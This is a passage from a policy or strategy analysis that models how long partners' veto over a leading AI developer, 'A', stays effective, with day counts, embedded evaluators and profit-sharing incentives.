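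The partners could gain time by placing evaluators permanently inside A's developer, an arrangement that Anthropic has committed to for its own work. If that removed the 11-week assessment, they would have 84 days instead of seven to demand a review. They could also offer A a larger share of the profits for as long as it complied. If that made staying worth 30 more to A, A would gain from an override only after 284 days, even with its doubts. This would cost the partners 30 and still not protect them indefinitely.

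Other values would change the dates, but the partners would face the same problem as long as the costs fell and the gain rose. They should treat the veto as strong protection for the first few months of A's lead and weak protection after that. Before the lead opened, they would need to have in place anything they could not accept losing, such as limits on what the models will do or the ability to run models of their own.
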